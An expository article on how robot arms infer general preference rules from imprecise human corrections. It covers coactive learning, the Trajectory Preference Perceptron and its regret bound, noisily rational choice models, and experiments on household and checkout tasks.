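# How robots learn general rules from vague or partial human corrections

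## What a correction tells a robot and what it leaves out

In learning from corrections, a person teaches a robot by watching it work and changing what it does when something looks wrong. Any such change is a *correction*, whether it is a push on the arm, a better path picked from a list, or a few spoken words. The method is part of reward learning, in which researchers try to infer what people want from how they behave instead of programming it by hand. Most of the experiments use robot arms that carry objects across tables and counters. Many motions would finish such a job without a collision, but people still care which one the robot picks.

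People seldom write these preferences down in advance. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), who trained robots for household chores and grocery checkout, give some examples in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*: a glass of water should travel upright and well away from electronic devices, a knife should keep clear of people, and a heavy item should go around a fragile one. Each is easy to state once someone has thought of it, but it is hard to think of them all before knowing where the robot will work and what objects will be around it. Jain and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to code such preferences into a motion planner beforehand. Preferences also differ between users, as Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*.

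*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes how a robot arm should hand over a mug using only five properties, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop. A person may want more of each property, want less of it, or not care. These choices alone give 242 distinct preferences, without accounting for how strongly each property matters. A person who could never write out the right combination can still object when they see the arm carry coffee over a keyboard.

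Unlike other kinds of teaching, a correction starts from something the robot was already doing. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) distinguishes demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, from physical corrections, in which the person pushes, pulls or twists the arm to fix part of its motion. Learning algorithms usually assume that a demonstration is close to the best possible motion, which is hard for a person who must hold seven joints in the right place at every moment. A command describes a motion without showing one, so the robot has to work out which motions fit the words. A rating, such as a thumbs-down, judges what the robot did but offers no alternative. Spoken corrections overlap with commands, but the speaker is reacting to a particular motion, which the robot can use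 to interpret the words.

### The cup and the laptop

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table, and its planned path passes over an open laptop. The owner, sitting at the laptop, pushes the arm away and slightly down. The cup swings around the far side of the laptop, and the owner lets go.

What should the robot do with this push? The simplest answer is *literal following*: the robot carries out exactly the change that the person made and infers no reason for it. Engineers have built this in several ways. The most common controller for robots that people touch is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In a simplified form, the controller applies

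u = K(q_planned − q) + B(v_planned − v),

where q is the arm's position, v its velocity, K the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damper. A push moves q away from the plan, and the arm gives way. Once the hand is gone, the spring term pulls the arm back. Nothing in the formula alters the plan itself, so the cup returns to its old path, over the laptop if it has not yet passed, and the next cup will take the same route.

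A robot can instead keep the change by smoothly bending its planned path at the point of the push, with both ends fixed, and then following the new path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, simulated this method in almost the same scene, with a coffee cup and a laptop that the simulated person wanted the robot to avoid. Each push bent the path locally, and the bends added up slowly. A second simulated robot used the same pushes to estimate how much the person cared about the laptop, then replanned its whole path. The second robot followed the desired path unaided after four corrections and needed fewer corrections than the robot that only bent its path.

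The bent path causes a worse problem if the owner has moved the laptop half a metre by the next day. A robot that stored the corrected waypoints (the successive positions that make up its path) will swerve around an empty patch of table and may carry the coffee straight over the keyboard. Avaei and colleagues say this happens because such methods record the shape of the motion, but not the surroundings or the reason for the adjustment.

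Losey and colleagues also compared impedance control with learning on a real seven-joint arm. Ten people corrected the robot when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. In all three tasks, people used less effort and spent less time in contact with the robot when it learned from their pushes. The study is good evidence that a robot should learn something from a push, but weaker evidence that it can work out what to learn, because each task had only one unknown preference besides path length and the experimenters had shown participants which motion to aim for.

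### Rules that explain the same push

With the preference left open, the push around the laptop fits several rules equally well:

- Keep the cup away from this laptop.
- Keep liquids away from electronics.
- Stay low over the table.
- Keep away from me.

The four rules recommend much the same motion in the scene where the push happened, but they differ when the scene changes. If a phone lies where the laptop used to be, only the second rule gives the robot a reason to avoid it. If the arm carries an apple instead of coffee, the second rule allows a direct path, but the first does not if it is read as covering anything the arm carries. If the owner moves to the other end of the table, the fourth rule sends the arm on a new detour unrelated to the laptop.

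Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a learning algorithm can fit the correction perfectly with any of these changes. They tested this ambiguity by placing a harmless cup beside a laptop and moving a simulated arm away from both. Every model trained on these movements learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had originally stood, rather than the laptop itself, which is no help once the laptop moves. The researchers produced the movements themselves, so the result does not show how often ordinary users create this ambiguity, but anyone's push in that scene would leave out the same information.

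Other information is missing because the correction is only a push. The push doesn't change the cup's destination, so the robot can't tell from it whether the owner wanted the cup there. The robot also can't tell how the owner would rank the many paths that neither of them tried. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) write in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a correction shows how a person would change the behaviour from one particular state, but not how that person would judge everything else.

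### Three kinds of imprecision

So far the push has been accurate, and the uncertainty has concerned only its reason. Real corrections are also imprecise in themselves.

A correction may improve the robot's motion without making it the best one possible. The owner moves the cup off the keyboard but leaves it near the edge of the screen, because the arm is heavy or because the worst of the danger has passed. A robot that treated the corrected path as ideal would learn to pass too close to the laptop. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a robot plans to carry a knife close to a flower, and the user drags one waypoint to a better position. The robot can infer that the new path is better than the old one, but not that it is ideal.

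People also change things they did not mean to change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a robot that holds a bag between two arms. A person can attend to only one arm at a time, and pushing that arm away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other arm. Taken alone, the push looks as if the person wants the bag squeezed. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *feature coupling* for cases like this, where one movement alters several properties of the motion at once. With the coffee cup, a sideways push can easily tilt the cup as well.

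Spoken corrections avoid that problem, but speakers leave things out. Hwang and colleagues distinguish instructions that omit the object, such as "Stay close", from those that omit the relation, such as "Table". If the owner says "Stay away" while the arm passes a laptop, a table and a person, the robot has to guess which object the owner means. "Laptop!" specifies the object but not the relation, which most human listeners would infer from the tone of voice.

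### Trajectories, features and rewards

To compare the candidate rules, a robot needs them in a form it can calculate with. A *trajectory* is the whole path of the robot's motion over time, often stored as a list of waypoints. The *context* is everything else that might matter, including the objects, the people and the task. A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory in its context. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) gives a typical feature for the laptop, which equals 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop, or zero when the hand is more than 0.3 metres away. The feature is therefore largest when the hand is directly above the laptop. Because the robot measures the distance from the laptop's current position, the feature still works after someone moves the laptop.

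Other features for the same scene are easy to define. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a simulated arm that carries coffee past a laptop, with features for the hand's distance from the laptop and from a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

Each feature has a *weight*, a number that says how much the feature counts and in which direction. A *reward function* combines features and weights into a single score for the trajectory, and a higher score means that the person would like the trajectory more. Most of the work on corrections has used the simplest combination, a weighted sum:

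R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ).

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ₁(ξ) is the total of the first feature along it, and w₁ is that feature's weight. If Φ₁ measures closeness to the laptop, a negative w₁ means "avoid the laptop", a positive one means "stay near it", and zero means the laptop is irrelevant. The robot infers the rule behind a push by estimating the weights. With good estimates, it can plan a trajectory for a table it has never seen.

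The weighted sum is a modelling choice that limits the robot to features on the list, so a robot without a feature for "electronics" cannot represent the rule about liquids and electronics. Avaei and colleagues keep the linear form because more flexible reward functions require asking the user many more questions. Wang and Fitzgerald instead use a more flexible, nonlinear function and train it on corrections from 120 people.

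### People as noisy choosers

The robot also needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their corrections. If it assumed that people always choose the best option, one careless push could rule out the true weights for good. Researchers therefore usually adopt the *noisily rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same model can cover corrections, demonstrations, comparisons and even the act of switching a robot off. For a choice between two trajectories, the probability that the person prefers the first is

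P(ξ₁) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) / (exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂))).

β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and when β is large the person picks the better one almost every time.

An example with invented numbers shows what one push can teach. Suppose the robot uses two features, closeness to the laptop and path length, each scaled from 0 to 1, and path length has a weight of −1. The robot is considering two hypotheses. Under the first, closeness to the laptop has a weight of −2. Under the second, its weight is 0 because the owner does not care about the laptop.

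| Trajectory | Closeness to laptop | Path length | Reward if laptop weight is −2 | Reward if laptop weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path over the laptop | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Pushed path around it | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

With β = 1, an owner who cares about the laptop prefers the pushed path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. An indifferent owner prefers it about 45% of the time, because the detour is longer. If the robot initially considered both hypotheses equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the push raises the chance that the owner cares to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.45), or about 62%. Even with β = 3, that chance is only about 73%, so one push is rather weak evidence.

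The push could also fit a rival rule, "avoid me". If closeness to the owner also falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and has the same weight of −2, this rule gives the pushed path the same 73% probability. The push therefore doesn't change the odds between "avoid the laptop" and "avoid me", and neither would a hundred identical pushes in the same scene. The robot can tell the two rules apart only in a situation where they disagree.

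A real push involves more than two options, since the owner could have pushed in any direction and by any amount. Losey and colleagues compare the corrected trajectory with all the others the person might have produced, and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the change. A small push may then mean only that pushing is tiring. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot never observes this set of alternatives, and that assuming the wrong set can make its estimate of the reward less accurate. The basic model is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines a linear reward with Boltzmann choice and treats a correction as a comparison with the robot's own motion.

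In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 participants to supervise a robot arm through 64 pick-and-place trials each. The robot's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of trials for some participants and in only 25% for others. More precise corrections took more physical effort, which supports the model's idea that people trade effort against precision. Participants' mistakes fit the model less well. They tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and give unnecessary ones to the competent robot, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. A single fixed β treats errors as noise unrelated to the robot's record, but these errors depended on it. A robot that took every uncorrected motion as approved would therefore be most misled when it was performing worst.

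## Learning from corrections that improve a motion without perfecting it

In *coactive learning*, a robot learns from corrections that, like the coffee owner's, improve its motion without making it ideal. The robot proposes a trajectory, the person responds with a somewhat better one, and the robot changes its reward function to raise the score of the person's trajectory relative to its own. The person never has to show the best trajectory or rate any trajectory.

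*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) introduced the method for web search and recommendation. In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) describe a search engine that lists pages A, B, C and D. If the user clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that they would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although that order is probably not the best possible either.

An older approach, the dueling bandit, also learns from comparisons, but the system picks both options and the person only says which is better. In coactive learning, the person supplies the second option, which points the system in a useful direction. In web-search simulations by Shivaswamy and Joachims, the basic coactive algorithm needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what a dueling bandit achieved after about 28,000.

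### Ways to offer a better path

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, brought coactive learning to Baxter, a two-armed robot that they trained for grocery checkout. Jain, Sharma and Saxena, in *Beyond Geometric Path Planning*, added household chores on another two-armed robot, the PR2. Early proposals can be far from what a person wants, so people watch them in a simulator before the robot moves. They can then improve on a proposal in three ways:

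- Re-ranking: a touch screen shows candidate trajectories in order of their current scores, and the person clicks on the first one that is better than the top one.
- Moving the arm by hand: when someone holds Baxter's wrist, the motors cancel the arm's weight, and the person can steer a waypoint to a better position. Jain and colleagues call this zero-G feedback.
- Moving a waypoint on screen: the PR2's hardware has no such mode, so the person drags the waypoint in a three-dimensional display.

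Re-ranking takes only a click, but it cannot help much when every candidate is bad. Moving a waypoint can produce a trajectory that the robot had not generated, and it also works well when a proposal has only one small error.

### Features for pairs of object properties

Jain and colleagues describe every object by a list of yes-or-no properties so that the robot can learn rules such as "keep liquids away from electronics". The properties in their example are heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop counts as fragile and electronic, and a glass table only as fragile.

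The robot links a waypoint to an object if the carried item comes close to the object there or passes above it. For each link it records four numbers: the distance to the object along each of the three axes, and a 1 or 0 for whether the object is directly below the carried item. Each pairing of a property of the nearby object with a property of the carried item has its own four weights. The six properties in the example give 36 pairs and 144 weights. To score a trajectory, the robot applies the weights of every pair that matches the two objects in each link, then adds up the results.

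Coffee is hot and liquid, so carrying it past the laptop involves four pairs: fragile–hot, fragile–liquid, electronic–hot and electronic–liquid. If the laptop is the only object nearby, a correction that moves the cup away changes the weights of all four pairs by the same amount. The robot will then tend to keep a glass of water away from a phone, which is what the owner wants. But it will also tend to keep a hot dish away from a glass table, which the owner may not have intended. The robot can learn different weights for the four pairs only from later corrections with other combinations of objects.

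Another 75 features describe the motion itself. Twenty-seven record where the arm's wrist and elbow go, which lets the robot learn to avoid contorted postures. Twenty-eight describe how much the carried object tilts and oscillates, and the remaining 20 measure its distance from nearby surfaces, the table, and the goal. Most of these features are computed separately for the beginning, middle, and end of the trajectory, because a cup may need different handling near the place where the robot sets it down.

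### The Trajectory Preference Perceptron

The learning algorithm is short. Jain and colleagues adapted it from the Preference Perceptron of Shivaswamy and Joachims and named it the *Trajectory Preference Perceptron*. In their notation y is the robot's proposed trajectory, ȳ is the corrected one, and Φ(y) is the list of feature values for y. All weights start at zero, and each round has four steps:

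1. The robot receives a task and samples a set of possible trajectories.
2. It scores each one with its current weights, w·Φ(y), and proposes the one with the highest score.
3. The person accepts the proposal or supplies a better trajectory ȳ.
4. The robot updates its weights: w ← w + Φ(ȳ) − Φ(y).

A feature's weight goes up if the feature is larger in the corrected trajectory than in the proposal, goes down if it is smaller, and stays the same if the correction left the feature unchanged. The rule has no step size to tune and requires no memory of earlier corrections. It also doesn't use the noisily rational model's reliability parameter β, which the probabilistic methods for learning from comparisons do use.

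For the sampling step, Jain and colleagues use a planner that grows a tree of random collision-free motions from the starting position. Such a planner can return many nearly identical paths, so they add artificial obstacles to force it to find different ones.

### A worked example with two tasks

An example with invented numbers shows how the update can go wrong and then recover. Suppose there are only two features, clearance from the laptop and path length, and the person's true weights are 1 for clearance and −0.5 for length. The robot does not know these weights and starts with an estimate of 0 for each.

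| Task and trajectory | Clearance | Length | True reward | Robot's score after first correction | Robot's score after second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one: near | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Task one: middle | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Task one: far | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.10 | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| Task two: short | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| Task two: medium | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
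| Task two: long | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.45 | 0.21 | −0.24 |

In task one, all three trajectories score zero, and the robot happens to propose the near one. The person corrects it to the middle one, which raises the true reward by 0.15, half of the maximum possible gain of 0.30. The update adds the difference in features, (0.3, 1.1) − (0.1, 1.0), so the new weights are (0.2, 0.1).

These weights already favour the far trajectory, which is the best one, even though the person never pointed it out. But they also reward length, because the middle path was a little longer than the near one and the robot cannot tell that the person only tolerated the extra length to gain clearance.

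The mistake shows up in task two, where all three paths have the same clearance, so the robot picks the longest. The person corrects it to the medium one, which gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, or 60%. The update is (0, −0.3), and the weights become (0.2, −0.2). The robot now chooses the best trajectory in both tasks, although the person never showed it the best one in either task.

The weights are still wrong, however, because the robot treats length and clearance as equally important, while the person cares only half as much about length. If a third task offered one path with clearance 0.3 and length 1.0 and another with clearance 0.5 and length 1.3, the person would prefer the longer path (−0.15 against −0.20). The robot would pick the shorter one (−0.14 against −0.16) and need another correction.

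### Measuring how much a correction helps

To determine how good corrections must be for this to work in general, Shivaswamy and Joachims compare each correction with the best one the person could have made. Let R*(y) be the person's hidden reward for trajectory y, and let y* be the best trajectory in the current task. A correction is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction α of the reward gap between the robot's proposal and y*, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The corrections in the example had α = 0.5 and α = 0.6.

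Some corrections fall short of any useful α, and some make the motion worse. To cover these, the definition includes a *slack* term, written ξ (a letter that elsewhere often stands for a trajectory):

R*(ȳ) ≥ R*(y) + α[R*(y*) − R*(y)] − ξ.

Suppose the best available improvement is 0.30 and α is 0.5. A correction that gains 0.15 needs no slack. If a clumsy push lowers the reward by 0.05, the slack is 0.20. Accepting a flawed proposal without correcting it also creates slack, here 0.15. The participants described earlier who withheld necessary corrections from an incompetent robot would therefore have added slack.

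With enough slack, the inequality describes any behaviour, so it is a real assumption only when the slack is claimed to be small. The robot doesn't need values for the fraction α or the slack ξ, since both appear only in the analysis. A weaker version requires corrections to close a fraction α of the gap only on average. Individual corrections may then point the wrong way without adding to the slack, if the others make up for them.

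Jain and colleagues measure the robot's performance by its average *regret*, the amount by which its proposals fell short of the best trajectories over T rounds:

REG = (1/T) Σ [R*(y*ₜ) − R*(yₜ)].

Because every round counts, a robot that learns slowly has high regret even if it ends up with good weights.

### Why the average regret falls

The proof compares how large the robot's weights can become with how much the corrections have improved its motions in total. It assumes that the person's hidden reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features, R*(y) = w*·Φ(y), and that no feature vector is longer than some number C.

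First consider the length of the weight vector. After one update,

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ·[Φ(ȳₜ) − Φ(yₜ)] + ‖Φ(ȳₜ) − Φ(yₜ)‖².

The middle term is zero or negative, because the robot proposed yₜ precisely for having the highest score under wₜ. The last term is at most 4C², since two vectors no longer than C can differ by at most 2C. The weights start at zero, so after T corrections their squared length is at most 4C²T, and

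‖w_T₊₁‖ ≤ 2C√T.

Now multiply the final weights by the person's true weights. The final weights are the sum of all the updates, so the product is the total improvement that the person has made:

w*·w_T₊₁ = Σ [R*(ȳₜ) − R*(yₜ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2C‖w*‖√T. If every correction improved the motion by the same amount, the total would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed this bound, which grows only in proportion to √T. The improvements must therefore get smaller on average, and if each closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, the gap must get smaller too.

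To turn this into a bound on regret, rearrange the definition of α-informative feedback:

R*(y*ₜ) − R*(yₜ) ≤ (1/α)[R*(ȳₜ) − R*(yₜ) + ξₜ].

Slack makes the bound looser, so it enters with a plus sign. (Jain and colleagues print a minus sign at this step, but the theorem they state is correct.) Adding up all the rounds and dividing by T gives

REG ≤ 2C‖w*‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ.

The same bound holds for expected regret when the corrections are α-informative only on average.

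The middle term in the first equation is guaranteed to be zero or negative only if the robot's proposal scores at least as high as the correction under the current weights. This is always true with re-ranking, because the person clicks on a trajectory lower on the robot's own list. But a person who moves a real robot's arm by hand can create a trajectory outside the sampled set, and the current weights might already score it above the proposal.

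If the correction's score is higher by εₜ, the squared length of the weights can grow by an extra 2εₜ in that round. The bound still shrinks at the same rate if these extra amounts stay below a fixed limit. In the worst case, they grow along with the weights, and the first term of the bound stops shrinking. This problem is most likely when the robot has ranked its candidates correctly but all of them are bad, a situation for which Jain and colleagues specifically recommend hand correction. In that case, the weights may be fine and the planner at fault.

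Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, point out that the learner gains little from a correction when its current model already scores the corrected version higher. A robot could skip these updates to keep the weights from growing too large, but the proof would then no longer limit the regret from the skipped rounds. Better weights would not reduce that regret, so the robot would need a planner that finds better candidates.

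### What the bound implies

Halving α doubles the first term. Because that term shrinks with the square root of T, the robot then needs four times as many corrections to bring it back to its earlier value. A person who closes a quarter of the gap each time can therefore still teach the robot, but may need to give four times as many corrections as someone who closes half. In simulations by Shivaswamy and Joachims, cutting α from 1.0 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than the factor of ten in the bound, partly because the simulated users often did better than the required minimum.

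Repeated corrections average out random errors but reinforce a consistent bias. If someone tilts the cup slightly with every push, and the average slack settles at 0.05 with α = 0.5, the second term stays at 0.1 however many corrections the person makes. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated search users whose choices did not fit a weighted sum of the features, regret levelled off above zero, as the bound suggests.

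No other algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims show this with a series of T tasks, each of which depends on a preference that played no part in earlier tasks. Whatever the algorithm proposes, there are true weights that make every proposal wrong, and its average regret is 2/√T even if the person always responds with the best option. Showing a robot perfect trajectories would therefore not help it with preferences that have never come up.

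The bound is far too loose to predict regret after a small number of corrections. In the worked example, the robot's average regret over two rounds was 0.275, while the bound with α = 0.5 is about 4.8. The bound would take more than 600 corrections to drop to 0.275. Any evidence that people can train a robot with five corrections therefore comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

The bound also limits average regret without guaranteeing that the robot finds the person's true weights. A robot that cannot distinguish "avoid the laptop" from "avoid me" incurs no regret from the confusion until the owner moves. The theorem allows the task to change in every round, so its bound on long-run average regret still holds after the move, but it does not limit how bad the first motion afterward might be. A bound on the average may be good enough when the risk is spilled coffee, but not when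 the robot is moving a knife near someone's hand.

### Experiments on household chores and grocery checkout

Jain and colleagues tested the algorithm on 35 household tasks with the PR2 and 16 checkout tasks with Baxter. The tasks included pouring water, moving egg cartons, carrying liquids near a laptop and handling knives near people. For the evaluation, experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 checkout trajectories from 1 to 5, but the learning algorithms never received these ratings.

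The main measure, nDCG@1, is the rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the best rating available for that task. A score of 1 means the robot ranked one of the best trajectories first. Since the lowest rating is 1, even the worst choice scores at least 0.2. The figures below are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, starting from an untrained robot.

| Method | Checkout (Baxter) | Household (PR2) |
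|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with some hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The learner in the third row is an adaptation of maximum margin planning, a method for learning from expert demonstrations. It also receives corrections, but it looks for weights that make every corrected trajectory better than all the alternatives. The worked example shows why this can fail. The middle trajectory in task one is exactly halfway between the near and far ones in both clearance and length, so no choice of weights can rank it above both. If the learner requires it to rank first, a single honest correction creates a requirement that no weights can meet, and more such corrections add more of these requirements.

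The comparison is fairly strong evidence against treating corrections as optimal, especially since Jain and colleagues gave the rival method an advantage by choosing one of its settings with hindsight. It is not evidence against maximum margin planning when people can give good demonstrations. The gap varied a lot between tasks. In household tasks that mostly concerned the carried object, such as pouring, the rival method scored 0.83 and theirs scored 0.93, compared with 0.36 and 0.78 when a person was nearby.

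Much of a robot's high score could come from general good handling, such as keeping things upright and moving them smoothly, rather than from learned rules about object properties. In their checkout experiments, Jain and colleagues also ran the algorithm with only some of its features. It scored 0.89 with all of them, 0.86 with only those that describe the carried object's tilt and oscillation, and 0.76 with only the property-pair features. These robots started each task from scratch, however, and property pairs should matter more when a robot applies what it has learned to a new task.

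Jain and colleagues tested that kind of transfer by training the robot with corrections on similar tasks, then changing the carried object, the surroundings or both. In one case, they replaced a carton of eggs with tomatoes. The trained robot started with better rankings than an untrained one in all three conditions, though changing both at once was the hardest. With more feedback, the untrained robot reached the same final performance.

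They also compared the perceptron with a model trained on expert ratings, which would be impractical to collect for every kind of task. On new tasks the rating-trained model did better at first, but it could not learn from further feedback, and the perceptron overtook it after about five corrections. When users gave weaker feedback, choosing the best of five random trajectories instead of improving on the robot's top candidates, the robot still reached the same ranking quality but took longer.

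### What the users did

Five people trained Baxter and two trained the PR2, each on ten tasks of increasing difficulty. All were undergraduates with no connection to the research, though both PR2 users already knew the display software. The participants gave feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory. On average this took about five corrections per task, three by re-ranking and two by moving a waypoint. As the tasks got harder, people moved waypoints more often, which suggests they wanted the extra precision.

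Training Baxter took an average of 5.5 minutes per task, ranging from 4.6 to 7.8 minutes depending on the user. There is no equivalent figure for the PR2 because people found it hard to adjust the robot's joints on a screen, and the time would have depended on their experience with the software.

The study shows that people can train a real robot this way in a reasonable time. It is much weaker evidence that the robot learned each person's own preferences. Two of the five Baxter users, on average, rated the trajectories other users had trained above those they had trained themselves. The study also did not include demonstrations of complete trajectories, so it cannot show that corrections are easier for people than demonstrations, although that is plausible for a seven-joint arm.

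Both the experiments and the theory also depend on the robot having the right description of the scene. Jain and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of the environment, including the properties of every object, and suggested that a vision system could supply the labels in practice. If the vision system fails to label a tablet as electronic, the robot will not apply what it has learned about electronics, however good its weights are. The researchers also designed the features by hand. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) drops the assumption that the learner starts with every relevant feature and lets users supply missing ones through critiques. This was an early way to handle corrections based on a concept the robot lacks.

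### Testing the assumption about people

The best direct evidence on whether real corrections are good enough for the theory to apply comes from web search. Shivaswamy and Joachims took records of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google, and used each student's clicks to build a ranking meant to improve on the original. The new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%, according to independent judges' ratings. The rest were ties, mostly because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing.

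Some students unknowingly received their search results in reverse order, and their clicks remained about as reliable. This is encouraging, because a robot's early proposals are often bad. But pushing a robot's arm takes more effort than clicking a link and, unlike a click, can have side effects such as tilting the cup. The supervisors in the pick-and-place study also made different mistakes depending on how competent the robot was, so the web search result may not apply to robots.

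*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that even in web search, the basic coactive algorithm can become unstable and ineffective when feedback is substantially biased or noisy. It proposes perturbing the results that users see. A robot could similarly perturb trajectories shown on a screen, but deliberately varying the path of a physical arm near people would be harder to justify.

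*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) relaxed the assumption that anyone can find the best option. It studied problems in which the computer cannot feasibly find the best solution and the expert makes only small local improvements, which is close to a person nudging one waypoint of a sampled path. The paper measured the expert's effort over time and proved limits on the average effort for the perceptron. In experiments, the simple perceptron was quite effective, and a more elaborate family of updates brought no significant gains. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) later derived the coactive update as a special case of a broader algorithm for learning from corrections to robots, with the same worst-case rate.

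The most general extension so far, by Tucker and colleagues, removes the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of features. It works with any model that gets better at predicting which of two options the person prefers. The regret bound keeps the same slack term, but the model's total prediction loss replaces 2C‖w*‖√T. There is no formula for that loss when the model is a neural network, so the theorem ties regret to how well the network predicts preferences but doesn't guarantee that it will predict them well.

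In the experiments, language models drafted text and a stronger model stood in for the person who edits it. The learner kept improving even when about 40% of the edits made the draft worse. But these simulated mistakes were mild, because whenever the simulator had to return a worse text, it chose the best of the worse candidates. People who correct a robot arm may make larger mistakes, and may make the same mistake every time.

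## Treating corrections as comparisons between trajectories

The Trajectory Preference Perceptron shifts its weights by the full difference in features between the original and corrected trajectories after every correction, even when the weights already favoured the corrected one. A *trajectory-level preference model* learns from the same pairs, but it first estimates how likely the person was to prefer the corrected trajectory. The less likely that preference seemed, the more the robot changes its reward function.

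### From a choice to a training loss

Under the noisily rational model, the probability that a person picks trajectory ξ from a set of options is proportional to exp(βR(ξ)). The odds between any two options therefore depend only on those two, whatever else the set contains, a property that follows from Luce's choice axiom in the theory of decision making. The robot can then set aside all the other pushes the person might have made and compare the corrected trajectory, ξ′, with the trajectory ξ that it replaced. Dividing the top and bottom of the two-option formula by exp(βR(ξ′)) gives

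P(ξ′ ≻ ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(ξ′) − R(ξ)])),

where ≻ means "better than, in the person's view". Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding ten points to every trajectory would change nothing, so comparisons can't tell the robot whether a motion is good in absolute terms.

To train the reward function, the robot looks for weights that make the observed corrections as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the loss

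L = −Σ log P(ξ′ ≻ ξ),

summed over all the corrections so far. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one step of gradient descent on a single correction is

w ← w + ηβ(1 − P)[Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)],

where η is a step size that the designer chooses. This is the perceptron's update multiplied by ηβ(1 − P), which shrinks towards zero as the robot comes to expect the correction.

The earlier push around the laptop lowered closeness to the laptop from 0.8 to 0.2 and raised path length from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 on closeness and −1 on length, and β and η both equal 1.

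| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on closeness to the laptop | 0 | −0.33 |
| Weight on path length | −1 | −0.89 |
| Reward of the planned path | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| Reward of the pushed path | −0.70 | −0.69 |
| Probability that the person prefers the pushed path | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| Loss | 0.80 | 0.68 |

One step is just enough for the robot to favour the path around the laptop. The step also weakens the penalty on length, the same side effect as in the perceptron example.

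The loss allows for occasional mistakes. If the owner pushes the cup around the laptop nine times and over it once by accident, the loss is lowest when the model gives the detour a probability of 90%. If all ten pushes agree, no finite weights minimise the loss, because larger weights always bring the probability closer to 1, so designers have to limit the size of the rewards or stop training early.

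### What a whole trajectory can and cannot tell

Like coactive learning, comparing trajectories doesn't assume that the correction is optimal. A reward function for whole trajectories can also capture preferences that can't be seen in any single waypoint, such as moving the arm smoothly or serving the guest before the host.

That second advantage depends on how the robot computes the score. Many methods score each waypoint separately and add up the results. If a waypoint records only the arm's position, an arm that sweeps steadily through ten positions gets the same total as one that jerks back and forth among them. To prefer the smooth motion, the robot needs features that span several waypoints, such as the measures of oscillation that Jain and colleagues used, or a waypoint description that includes velocity.

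The robot can't tell from a comparison between two trajectories which moment was wrong. Suppose it scores a trajectory by the average value of 30 waypoints, and only five of them pass over the laptop. A single update lowers the value of all 30 by the same amount. Waypoints that appear in both trajectories cancel out, so it helps to compare only the stretch that the person changed. Within that stretch, the robot needs further corrections to separate the bad waypoints from the harmless ones.

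The alternative is a *timestep-level* comparison, which matches each moment of the corrected motion with a moment of the original and assumes that the corrected one is better. One correction then supplies many comparisons, each about a particular part of the motion. But a good detour can include moments that look worse on their own, such as when the cup moves away from its destination.

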